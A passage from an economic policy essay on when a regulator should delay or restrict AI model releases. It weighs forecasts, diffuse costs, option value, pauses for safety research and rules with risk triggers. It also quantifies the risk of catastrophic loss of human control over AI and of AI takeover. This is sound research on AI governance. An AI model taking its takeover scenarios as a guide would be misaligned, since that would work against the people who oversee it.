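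The evidence that the law caused all this is weaker. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) object that the study has no control group and probably overstates how many apps the law drove out. Janßen and colleagues acknowledge that unaffected apps are hard to find, because the law applies to any firm that handles Europeans' data. They also surveyed 650 German developers. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had built an app and then decided not to launch it. These answers suggest that the law had an effect, but they don't support one as large as the headline numbers.

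The 32% isn't the law's net cost either, because it doesn't subtract the value of better privacy. Apps did become less intrusive, though that trend had started before the law. The benefits of privacy are spread across many people, so a study that measures only the apps will make almost any privacy law look bad.

How much people use AI is a poor guide to the products lost during a delay. Programmers' tools record every change, so an analyst could work out how much less code people would write, but the proportional loss in finished products could be much smaller. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) compared more than 100,000 software developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. The combined effect of autocomplete and two kinds of AI agent was large at the start of the production process and much smaller at the end.

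| Measure | Increase after adopting all the tools |
|---|---|
| Saved changes to the code ("commits") | 180% |
| Projects worked on | 50% |
| Releases | 30% |

The researchers attribute the drop to work that people still do, such as reviewing code and launching products. An analyst who assumed that output rises in proportion to commits would overestimate the effect on releases by a factor of six.

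Even the number of releases may overstate the benefit. More new apps appeared in three of the four app stores in the study, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The study also leaves out software that companies write for themselves, which could account for much of the value.

These results make it risky to apply the privacy study's 32% to AI. In that study, fewer new apps meant fewer successful ones. But Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps brought no extra use, at least at first. If AI mainly adds apps that few people want, a delay that prevents them does little harm. An agency should therefore estimate how many useful products a delay would prevent, and treat counts of code, messages or even apps as weak evidence.

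### Lost trust in later warnings

An unnecessary restriction may also make people less willing to obey the next one. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most closely with tornado warnings.

Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, surveyed people within a month of a tornado warning. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take protective action. This is a little odd, because a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict how common its residents thought false alarms were.

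*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no such effect in surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern US. About 30% of them lived in counties where every tornado warning in the previous five years had been false. The share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action, and residents believed the warnings were more accurate than they were.

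Two sources disagree about what a University of Washington experiment showed. PreventionWeb reported it as the first evidence that false alarms make people ignore weather warnings. Lim and colleagues cite it as evidence against that effect, because lowering the share of false alarms didn't significantly improve compliance. Both descriptions could be fair if the effect is real but small. Lim and colleagues also cite a study in which missed tornadoes reduced trust in the weather service as well, so an agency can't protect its reputation just by issuing fewer warnings.

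According to Victoria University of Wellington's *As communities face more frequent hazard warnings, we need better systems* (2026), research generally suggests that false alarms don't put people off responding as long as they understand the reason for the warning. Ugarov cites the Washington experiment as finding that giving people a probability reduces the cry-wolf effect. He estimates that adding probabilities to tornado warnings would save the US between $76 million and $139 million a year, mainly by reducing deaths and injuries.

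It isn't clear how well the tornado comparison applies to AI. Sheltering from a tornado takes a few minutes, while a developer that obeys an order may lose billions of dollars, and so has a strong incentive to resist. People can also see afterwards whether a tornado came. After an AI restriction, they usually can't tell whether the harm would have happened, so their trust in the agency depends on whether its reasons convince them. Officials handled this badly when they suspended Fable 5 without publishing their tests.

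The agency can still estimate what lost trust might cost. Suppose each unnecessary delay makes the next one five percentage points less effective, because developers go to court and users find ways around the order. The expected damage after a warning is $70.2 billion, so losing five points would add $3.5 billion to the expected loss. About 86% of the delays that follow a warning are unnecessary, so the average cost in lost trust is about $3 billion per delay. If the effect lasted for several warnings, the cost would be several times higher.

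### Reworking the example

Suppose the agency's economists estimate diffuse costs of $25 billion for products that nobody builds, $12 billion for effects that appear years later and $3 billion for lost trust. Adding this $40 billion to the direct costs raises C to $60 billion and the threshold from 5% to 15%. A warning from the testing team that raises the estimated probability of an attack to 14% would have justified a delay under the old threshold, but it no longer does.

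If the agency acted on the team's warnings anyway, it would delay 11.4% of models, at an average cost of $6.84 billion across all models. There is a 1.6% chance that a model is dangerous and the team catches it, and each such delay prevents $400 billion of damage, so the average benefit is $6.4 billion. The agency would therefore lose about $0.4 billion per model compared with ignoring the forecast. When the agency counted only direct costs, acting on the warnings appeared to gain $4.1 billion per model.

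Suppose the economists also count diffuse harms. After an attack, people might avoid crowded places and distrust laboratories for years. Including these harms raises L from $500 billion to $750 billion, which lowers the threshold to 10%. Acting on the warnings then gains $2.8 billion per model.

The next table shows the average gain per model from acting on the team's warnings rather than ignoring them, for a range of costs and losses.

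| Total cost of the delay | Attack does $500 billion of damage | $750 billion | $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $4.1 billion | $7.3 billion | $10.5 billion |
| $40 billion | $1.8 billion | $5.0 billion | $8.2 billion |
| $60 billion | −$0.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.0 billion |
| $80 billion | −$2.7 billion | $0.5 billion | $3.7 billion |

Someone who counts only diffuse costs will conclude from the first column that the agency should ignore the warnings, while someone who counts only diffuse harms will conclude from the top row that the warnings are even more valuable than they seemed.

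Diffuse harm from the model's ordinary use has a large effect on whether a delay is justified. Suppose a year of extra fraud and fake videos would do $10 billion of damage. A delay would prevent it, so C falls from $60 billion to $50 billion, and acting on the warnings gains $0.7 billion per model even if L is only $500 billion. Adding the $10 billion to L instead would not be enough to justify a delay. After a warning, a dollar of harm from ordinary use counts about nine times as much as a dollar of harm from the attack, because the harm from ordinary use is certain without a delay, while the attack has only a 14% chance of happening and a delay would prevent only 80% of its damage.

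### Working backwards from the decision

The economists' $40 billion is a guess, and the methods behind it can easily be wrong by a factor of two or more. An agency that doesn't trust the figure can instead use break-even analysis to calculate how large the diffuse costs would have to be to change its decision.

After a warning, the delay prevents about $56 billion of expected damage (14% of $400 billion), so it is worthwhile if its total cost, C, is below that amount. The direct costs are $20 billion, so the diffuse costs would have to exceed $36 billion to make the delay not worthwhile. The agency doesn't need to know whether the diffuse costs are $5 billion or $30 billion, because it would order the delay in either case.

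It then has to judge whether $36 billion is plausible. That is about a fifth of the $172 billion in value that American consumers get each year from all their AI tools. It would be a lot to lose from delaying one model for a year, since people can keep using the others and the $20 billion already includes the service they lose. But the consumer survey leaves out scientific discovery, and the mobile phone forecast shows how badly people can underestimate a new technology. Anyone who opposes the delay should be able to say which products or discoveries worth $36 billion it would prevent, and why.

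The agency can do the same for diffuse harms. If C is $60 billion, the delay is worthwhile after a warning as long as an attack would do more than about $534 billion of damage. The recorded damage is $500 billion, so diffuse harms of about $34 billion would be enough. Someone who accepts the full $40 billion of diffuse costs and still opposes the delay has to believe that a catastrophic attack would do very little unrecorded, lasting harm.

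Break-even analysis shows people which number they disagree about, and sometimes shows that the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. If the agency's estimates of C ranged from $25 billion to $50 billion, for example, it could order the delay without agreeing on one estimate. The analysis doesn't settle the argument if the plausible range includes the break-even point.

### What a study of the costs is worth

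The agency can also pay for research into the costs and value that research as it would a forecast. Suppose the team has issued a warning and C is equally likely to be $20 billion or $60 billion. The average is $40 billion, which is below $56 billion, so without a study the agency would order the delay.

Now suppose a study could reveal the true cost before the agency decides. If the cost is $20 billion, the agency orders the delay as planned and the study makes no difference. If the cost is $60 billion, the agency releases the model and avoids paying $60 billion to prevent $56.1 billion of damage, which saves $3.9 billion. Each result is equally likely, so the study is worth half of that saving, or about $1.9 billion.

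The study is worth much less if the agency has to commission it before hearing from the testing team. When the team gives no warning, the agency releases the model whichever cost is correct, so the study is useful only in the 11.4% of cases with a warning. That reduces its value to about $220 million, which would still pay for many surveys. The results might also help with later models.

The value also depends on where the possible costs lie.

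| Possible costs, equally likely | Choice after a warning without a study | Value of learning the true cost |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion or $50 billion | Delay | 0 |
| $20 billion or $60 billion | Delay | $1.9 billion |
| $20 billion or $100 billion | Release | $18.1 billion |

In the last row, the average cost is $60 billion, so the agency would release the model without a study. If a study showed that the cost was only $20 billion, the agency could order a delay that prevents $56 billion of damage. Here, research into the costs of restriction makes a restriction possible, although people who worry about AI risk might expect such research to favour their opponents.

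Real studies make mistakes, and even a fairly accurate one can be worthless. Suppose the cost is either $20 billion or $60 billion, and a study identifies the right one 80% of the time. If it reports the high cost, the true cost still has a 20% chance of being low, so the expected cost is $52 billion. That is below $56 billion, so the agency orders the delay whatever the study finds. The study would have to be right more than 90% of the time to have any value, and at 95% it would be worth about $0.9 billion.

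If the cost is either $20 billion or $100 billion, a study with the same 80% accuracy is worth about $10 billion, because the agency would release the model without a study but hold it back if the study reported low costs. Hausman's estimates for voice messaging varied by a factor of four, so an agency should expect rough answers from this kind of research.

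## Deciding whether to act now, wait or slow down

On the planned release date, the agency can hold the model back for a few weeks while the testing team works, then choose between releasing it and delaying it for a year once the results arrive. The forecast is worth $4.1 billion, so waiting for it makes sense if the wait costs less than that. A year's delay costs $20 billion, or about $385 million a week, so the longest worthwhile wait is almost 11 weeks. If diffuse effects raise the cost of a year's delay to $60 billion and the damage from an attack to $750 billion, the longest worthwhile wait falls to under two and a half weeks.

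### What it is worth to keep a choice open

In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices like whether to build on a stretch of wilderness. A government can leave the land alone now and still build next year, but it can't bring the wilderness back once it has built. If the government will know more next year about what the land is worth, waiting has an extra benefit, called option value, because the government can still act on what it learns. An analyst who only compares building now with never building will miss this benefit and recommend building too often.

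In the running example, option value depends on how well the agency could reverse a release. Suppose it releases the model on time and no attack happens before the tests finish. If the team then gives a warning, the agency can withdraw the model for a year, at the usual cost of $20 billion. But by then someone may have copied the model or used it to learn what they needed, so the withdrawal may prevent less than the 80% of harm that a delay would have prevented.

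| Share of the harm that a withdrawal would prevent | Value of the forecast if the agency releases first | Extra value if it waits for the results | Longest worthwhile wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | $4.1 billion | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | $2.5 billion | $1.6 billion | 4 weeks |
| 40% | $0.9 billion | $3.2 billion | 8 weeks |
| 0% | 0 | $4.1 billion | 11 weeks |

The third column shows the option value of waiting. This value is small for a model that runs only on the developer's computers, like Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic switched off within hours of the government's order. It is much larger for a model that anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

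Waiting is partly irreversible too. The agency can end a delay at any time, but it can't give people back the weeks they spent without the model or save patients who have already died waiting for a treatment. If a long delay would do further lasting damage, such as bankrupting the developer, releasing the model also has option value.

Winter and Bullock argue in *Radical Optionality* that if AI could transform society, the case for keeping governments' options open is "overwhelmingly strong", partly because technology often moves faster than law. Some options take little effort to set up. For example, an agency can obtain the legal power to withdraw a model, and check that the developer can carry out the withdrawal, long before one is needed. But an option, like a forecast, is useful only if it could change what the agency does.

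### Learning by waiting and learning by use

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) distinguishes between learning about a technology's dangers by waiting and learning about them by doing. Learning by waiting relies on evidence that arrives with time even if nobody expands the technology's use, such as the results of a test that researchers are still running. Learning by doing relies on evidence that appears only when more people use the technology. Delaying wider use allows time for the first kind of learning but postpones the second.

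Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study what can be learned by waiting. In their example, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. There is a 20% chance that the new technology will cause a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. If the disaster happens, half the sectors using the technology can't switch back, and each suffers damage worth one to five times its output. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a disaster falls from 20% to about 13% after ten years without one and 8% after twenty.

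A sector should adopt the new technology once the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss. The expected loss is the current chance of disaster, multiplied by the chance that the sector can't switch back and by everything it would then lose. The sectors with the least to lose should adopt first. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, it takes about 40 years before every sector should be using the new one. If the new one improves by 3.8% a year, it takes almost 60 years.

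In this example, the better technology should spread more slowly because its power to do damage grows as fast as its usefulness. Fast growth also puts most of the benefits far in the future, so starting a few years late gives up little of the total. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, the first sectors should adopt the faster-growing technology after about 9 years and the slower-growing one after about 18, though the faster-growing one should finish spreading later. If the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster growth favours faster adoption at every stage.

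These results depend on the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend it by arguing that people can discover many misuses without widespread adoption. They acknowledge that early use might teach people more, in which case experiments in a few sectors could be worthwhile.

*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion because it assumes that people can learn about a harm only through use. Under that assumption, a delay teaches them nothing, while faster adoption brings both the benefits and the evidence sooner. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in *Economic Policy*, gives misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as examples of harms that are hard to assess outside a real market.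 The argument for faster adoption is stronger when people can reverse it. In a newspaper article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that AI's harms may be hard to reverse and recommends small experiments instead of a pause.

Learning by use works well for common, mild harms, such as students no longer doing their own homework, but badly for the attack in the running example. Suppose the agency releases the model, and the attack, if it is coming, is equally likely in any month of the year. One month without an attack lowers its probability only from 2% to 1.84%, while a clean report from the testing team lowers it to 0.45%. It would take more than nine such months to lower the probability as much as that report does. If the danger is real, the agency will probably learn of it from the attack itself, unless the developer's records show people trying to prepare one.

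Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) propose a compromise in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The regulator either allows a system's immediate release or requires a limited trial, then uses the results of any trial to decide whether to release the system or withdraw it. In their analysis, this gives the best outcome for society, but taxing developers for expected harm doesn't, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. A trial among vetted users would probably reveal the milder harms, but it wouldn't show much about deliberate attacks, since the attackers would not be among the users.

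### A limit on how fast a technology spreads

Developers usually know more about their systems than regulators do, and they may gain more from success or lose less from a disaster than the public does. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a policy that protects the public even if the regulator doesn't know how large these differences are.

In their analysis, a technology is either good or bad, and a firm chooses how far to scale it up. The firm can stop at any point but can't scale back down. The firm and the regulator both learn as time passes and as the technology is used, and the firm learns at least as much as the regulator. Using only what it knows, the regulator works out how far it would scale the technology by each date if it were in control, and makes that the legal maximum. This is an adaptive speed limit, because the maximum changes as the regulator learns.

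Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy, including any tax, offers a better guarantee in the worst case. The argument has two parts:

- The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator then can't do better than follow its own best path, so no policy can guarantee more than that path delivers.
- Under the limit, the public never does worse than that. If the firm stops short of the maximum, it has learned something bad or wants to wait for more evidence. The firm is keener on risk than the public, so a reason strong enough to stop the firm is strong enough for the public too.

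For example, the agency might allow a developer one million users in the first month and ten million in the second. If the developer notices people asking for help with dangerous viruses and stops expanding at three million users, the public benefits from that information even though the agency never sees it.

An earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), shows that a tax can leave the expected harm to the public with no upper limit. As long as nothing goes wrong, a firm may stay just optimistic enough to pay the tax and continue, even though the regulator would stop if it had the same evidence. A second theorem in the 2026 paper shows that if the technology has a finite number of levels, the adaptive limit is the only policy that both has the best guarantee and would never give the regulator reason to replace it partway through.

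The guarantee covers what the firm might learn and how much it cares about harm. It doesn't cover the initial probability that the technology is bad, which the firm and the regulator are assumed to agree on. A regulator who starts at 0.1% will set a much looser limit than one who starts at 10%, and the theorem holds for both. The result therefore doesn't help an agency decide which forecast to believe. It also assumes that the firm has no competitors and that the regulator can measure and enforce the limit.

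Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide and how to enforce it. They think the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments now looks premature, because people have since learned a great deal from more powerful systems, which have not caused significant harm. They also think policy action of any kind may still be some way off.

### Buying time for safety research

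A delay can also give researchers time to make AI systems safer. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, November 2026) examines how much time they would need. It considers two promises that a regulator might make. The first is to limit the chance in any month of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The second is to delay no advance by more than a year, so that a rival can't take the lead.

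Gan takes most of the numbers from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. At full speed, AI takes 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the top human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe during that time. The ceiling is about 1.6% a month for each of three companies. Gan then works out whether the regulator can keep both promises.

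1. Without any safety research, merely running the final AI system would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times.
2. If all of a developer's computing power went to safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole task would take at least 17.2 months.
3. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of delay.
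4. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would be too short, and no policy could keep both promises.

This is a minimum, because a developer also needs computing power to build the AI. Gan's solution is for the developer to devote all its computing power to safety research for a year, then follow the original 18-month path. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the path uses an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest still goes to safety research. This keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes.

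| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of five-year services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | 0 |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 69% of the assumed level | 8% | 13% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | As assumed | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then part of the spare computing power on safety | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% |

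Gan's headline comparison is 8% against 75%, but the 8% applies when research is less productive than assumed. At the same productivity, the comparison is 2% against 75%. The 13% loss sounds mild only because the most valuable services come late in the five years. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, and the total loss would be about 1.8 times what they would have received in the first two years at full speed.

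Gan doesn't put the risk and the lost services in the same units, but we can compare them using the action threshold. Cutting the risk from 75% to 8% is worth giving up 13% of five years of AI services if the harm from the catastrophe would exceed about a fifth of the full five years' value. If the risk at full speed were only 5%, the same policy would cut it to about 0.3%, and the harm would have to be almost three times that full value to justify the policy, which a permanent loss of control over AI could easily reach.

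All these results depend on untested judgments. Other forecasters cited in the paper put the danger much lower. One gives a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers have medians of 5% to 10%. How much danger a month of safety research removes is even less certain, because nobody has measured it. Gan's figure is 8.3% a month at the usual level of effort. It comes from the AI Futures Project's opinion that strict risk assessments would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%, and from Gan's decision to represent those assessments as a year's pause. The 57% and 69% requirements are fractions of this figure, so they are just as uncertain. Gan also assumes that developers obey and leaves out the rival's behaviour.

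The general lessons are more reliable than the numbers. Slowing down without useful safety research can increase the risk, because people are exposed to each dangerous system for longer. In Gan's scenario, cutting capability research to 7.7% of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points if safety research achieved nothing. A monthly ceiling on risk also gives little protection by itself, because a developer who stayed exactly at the ceiling for 30 months would run a 77% risk of catastrophe.

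Safety research doesn't always require a delay. Gan's companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), considers shifting computing power from customers to safety research while capabilities advance on schedule. In this scenario, customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is lower.

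### When delay costs lives

Counting only lost services leaves out the people who die while waiting for better medicine. The economist Charles Jones has modelled a choice about AI that speeds up economic growth but may cause human extinction. According to Acemoglu and Lensman, the best choice in his model depends crucially on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much wellbeing more consumption can bring.

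Suppose success with AI would make life v times as valuable as it is now, and failure would cause human extinction. The gamble is worthwhile if the probability of extinction is below 1 − 1/v. If greater wealth would make life twice as valuable, the limit is 50%. If it would make life only 10% more valuable, because people already have enough, the limit is about 9%. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that Jones's tolerable risk rises greatly if AI can also lower death rates, because people would gain years of life as well as wealth.

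The philosopher Nick Bostrom considers only people alive today, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years, 35 times as many. Launching it immediately would then raise their life expectancy as long as the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

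Those limits apply to a choice between launching immediately and never launching. The answer changes if people can also wait while safety research continues. The table gives the best delay in Bostrom's basic timing model.

| Fall in the risk from each year of safety work | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
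| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

People should keep waiting while another year of safety work lowers their risk from AI by more than that year's risk of dying from something else, which is 2.5% in this example. If safety work halves the risk from AI every year, they should launch when it falls to a little over 3%. If safety work cuts the risk by only 10% a year, waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk falls to almost 19%.

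The results depend heavily on value judgments. With no safety progress and a 50% risk, the best choice is to launch immediately. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, the best choice is never to launch. If life after superintelligence would also be twice as good, launching immediately is again the best choice.

Bostrom's table leaves out future generations, which matters at least as much. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) instead weighs AI risk against the risk that something else destroys humanity. If that other risk is 0.1% a year, and AI starts with a 20% risk that safety work halves each year, humanity should wait about seven years, compared with 2.6 years for the people in Bostrom's table. Even so, Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

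Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly in favour of rushing, a position he calls abhorrent in present circumstances. One reader's comment on the paper predicts that people will quote it as a general case for acceleration. But Bostrom warns that a decision about timing has to consider important factors the paper leaves out, and many of its calculations favour a late pause. Researchers would move quickly until they had a system capable of becoming superintelligent, then study it for months or a few years before full deployment. They could also test it repeatedly, launching early if it passed and waiting longer if it failed, which adds option value that a fixed delay lacks.

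Gan's main scenario favours an early pause instead. If a developer pauses for a year at the start and moves its research computing power to safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 15%, and starting later does no better. The results differ because Bostrom expects safety research to become much more productive once the dangerous system exists, while Gan's main scenario keeps its productivity constant. If productivity triples as AI improves and half of the early knowledge becomes obsolete, the best time to pause in Gan's scenario is after about nine months, but waiting until then only lowers the risk from 30% to 27%.

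Bostrom also lists ways in which a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another one later. Work may move to less careful developers. Chips and algorithms may keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. A temporary pause could also turn into a permanent ban, which would remove the option to go ahead that the pause was supposed to preserve.

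### Anthropic's six-week delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. No incident had prompted the decision, and smaller-scale research would continue. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities.

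In its December response to Amodei's essay, the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Such a small effect is plausible because other developers can keep working, and Anthropic can make up some of the lost time with what it learns from smaller experiments.

A delay with such a small effect on dangerous capabilities probably has little effect on the benefits of advanced AI too. At Bostrom's assumed death rate, a delay of two and a half days would add about 1 in 6,000 to each person's chance of dying before those benefits arrive. In Gan's scenario, two and a half more days of safety research at the usual pace would remove about 0.7% of the later danger. If both sets of assumptions are right, the delay would be worthwhile whenever the chance of catastrophe was above roughly 2.4%. Separately,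 Anthropic's customers would lose out if their next model arrived six weeks late.

The delay could do far more good if Anthropic used the six weeks for extra safety research. Moving all the computing power it normally spends on capability research to safety for that time would remove about 13% of the later danger from its own models, again at Gan's assumed productivity. Anthropic is continuing some capability research, so the real figure would be lower. Outsiders can't judge how much lower without knowing what the company is doing with the chips it had reserved for training.

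A delay of "at least six weeks" can be extended, so it has some option value if Anthropic is willing to extend it. If the company would start training in January whatever it found, the delay would allow extra research but have no option value.

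## Writing forecasts into rules for imposing and lifting restrictions

So far the agency has decided on each model separately. It could instead write a rule in advance that sets out which forecast leads to which restriction and what must happen before the restriction ends. A rule lets officials act quickly and lets developers plan. The agency would also find it harder to change its threshold after seeing a forecast it dislikes.

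### From a calculation to a rule

Abaluck's June 2026 proposal, which includes the question about GPT-7 and a biological attack, contains most of what such a rule needs. A government agency or its contractor would use several AI models as forecasters and give them read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. The models would estimate the probability of dangerous events 1, 3, 6 and 12 months ahead. If a probability rose high enough, developers would have to pause work on more advanced models while people carried out an audit.

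| Part of the rule | Abaluck's proposal | The running example |
|---|---|---|
| Event | An AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people, with access to GPT-7 as a substantial cause | An attack that uses the new model does at least $100 billion of damage |
| Condition | OpenAI gives developers general access before June 1, 2028, without stronger biosecurity safeguards | The developer releases the model on the planned date |
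| Horizon | June 1, 2029 | One year after release |
| Forecasters | Several AI models with inside access, plus superforecasters until the models match them | The testing team |
| Trigger level | Left open | 5% |
| Response | A pause, then an audit | A one-year delay |
| Test for lifting | The forecast risk of resuming falls for a fixed period | The forecast risk of release stays below 5% for four weeks |

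The biggest gap is the trigger level. Abaluck leaves it for separate analysis and gives only one clear case, that a chance of extinction above 10% within a year would demand immediate action. The threshold formula can give a trigger level, but only for a specific response. If each death in the GPT-7 question counts as a $10 million loss, a million deaths cost $10 trillion. A pause that cost $200 billion and halved the risk would then have a threshold of 4%. A cheaper response, such as checking the identity of customers who ask about dangerous viruses, would have a lower threshold.

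The rule for lifting a pause should require the risk to be below a stated level, not just to have fallen, because a drop from 30% to 20% still leaves it far too high. The forecast must also assume that work resumes. Otherwise the agency could lift the pause on a reassuring forecast, then have to reimpose it when the risk jumps. In the running example, waiting four weeks to confirm that the risk is below 5% costs about $1.5 billion.

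Frequent forecasts also raise the risk of false alarms. Suppose random error pushes the forecast for a harmless model over the trigger in one week out of a hundred. If the errors are independent, a weekly forecast has a 41% chance of causing at least one false alarm in a year, and a dashboard that tracks five such events has a 93% chance. Requiring two high forecasts in a row would help, but less than it would if errors were independent, because a forecaster who is wrong this week will probably still be wrong next week.

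Abaluck suggests combining the risks into one headline number, perhaps by taking the largest. But if three unrelated dangers each have a 4% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is about 12%, and a rule based only on the largest would count just 4%. Adding up the expected losses is safer.

The rule also has to cover the case where no forecast arrives. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a comment by the Institute for Security and Technology, discusses a US framework under which the government's AI testing centre must evaluate models before release, but developers may go ahead if it misses its deadline. A developer could then benefit from delaying the evaluation. The default should be whatever the agency would do without a forecast, which in the running example is to release the model. The comment also warns against defining events vaguely. Four years after Congress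 passed a law on reporting "critical" cyber incidents, nobody has settled what "critical" means.

### Triggers based on what a model can do

Many developers already use a different kind of rule, called an if-then commitment. They promise that if a model shows a certain ability, they will add certain safeguards or stop. Abaluck objects that abilities can be a poor guide to danger, and that tests may reveal them only after a dangerous change has happened.

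The opposing argument is that abilities are much easier to measure than risk. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) accept that a limit on risk is the right standard in principle, but consider AI risk estimates too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend that companies set a limit on risk, work out which abilities would push a model past it, and mainly test for those abilities.

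For example, suppose the agency puts the chance of an attack at 1% for a model that can't guide a novice through the laboratory work and 8% for one that can. Only the second figure is above 5%, so the ability to guide a novice becomes the trigger. The agency still relies on a forecast, but it makes it once, when it writes the rule, and has time to debate it.

That forecast can be wrong in either direction. OpenAI's o3 matched experts on a virology test. A strict rule based on that test would have restricted models whose practical help to novices was too small for Active Site's trial to detect.

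Companies can also rewrite their own commitments. Sixteen of them promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to define intolerable levels of risk. An opinion article in The Business Times, *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, claims that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition grew. A regulator would find it harder to move a threshold unnoticed, especially after publishing the calculation behind it. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the US government to prepare thresholds for AI that automates AI research, with resources shifted towards safer work if a company crosses one. They are unsure whether slowing AI down would do more good than harm.

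### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives an example of a rule that limits risk directly, under which no company may run more than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe in a month. The group thinks regulation could cut the risk from 75% in its 18-month full-speed scenario to about 40% while keeping the US ahead of China. The limit is roughly 1% because three companies each running a 0.94% risk a month would reach a combined risk of 40% over 18 months.

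The limit therefore reflects what the group thinks the US can achieve alone, and the group calls it enormously high. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour, which is less than one in a million for an aircraft that flies non-stop for a month. A monthly limit also lets the total risk grow if the work takes longer, which a limit on the total would prevent. If slower development stretched the 18 months to 30, three companies at the monthly limit would run a combined risk of about 60%.

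Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate each company's risk, and the government would take a weighted average. Suppose three assessors report monthly risks of 0.2%, 0.4% and 3%. The simple average is 1.2%, so the company must slow down, but without the third assessor it would be 0.3% and the company could carry on. Whoever picks the assessors may therefore in effect decide whether the company has to slow down.

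The AI Futures Project acknowledges that companies would pressure assessors and that a government could use the assessors' judgements to punish a company it disliked. It suggests starting with simpler rules, such as requiring every company to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that it publishes. Those rules are easier to check, but they slow both safe and dangerous work.

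A bill that Anthropic has proposed to Congress would set a minimum severity of harm. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the government could block a model only if it risked $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths and injuries. An evaluator would have 72 hours to report such a risk, and a federal judge would decide. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* adds that the risk must be "imminent", which different judges could take to mean very different probabilities.

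Whether a restriction is worth imposing depends on its cost and the probability of the harm, as well as the harm's size. A one-year delay that costs $20 billion isn't worth imposing to prevent $1 billion of damage, even if the damage is certain. If a $1 billion loss has a 5% chance of occurring, a restriction that would prevent 80% of it is worthwhile only if it costs less than $40 million. For harms near the bill's minimum, a court would need cheaper options than blocking the whole model.

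### Forecast-triggered disaster aid

Aid agencies have used rules like this for about a decade. They agree in advance on a forecast, a sum of money and a list of actions, and release the money when that forecast is issued instead of waiting for the disaster. In Mozambique, for example, WFP, the UN's food agency, draws on a UN fund if, between 96 and 6 hours before a cyclone makes landfall, forecasters predict winds above 119 km/h.

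Some plans have two trigger levels, one for preparing and one for acting. WFP reports that before another storm, two Mozambican provinces reached the first level but only one reached the second. An AI agency could do the same by drafting an order and arranging extra tests when the risk passes 2%, and imposing the delay only if the risk passes 5%.

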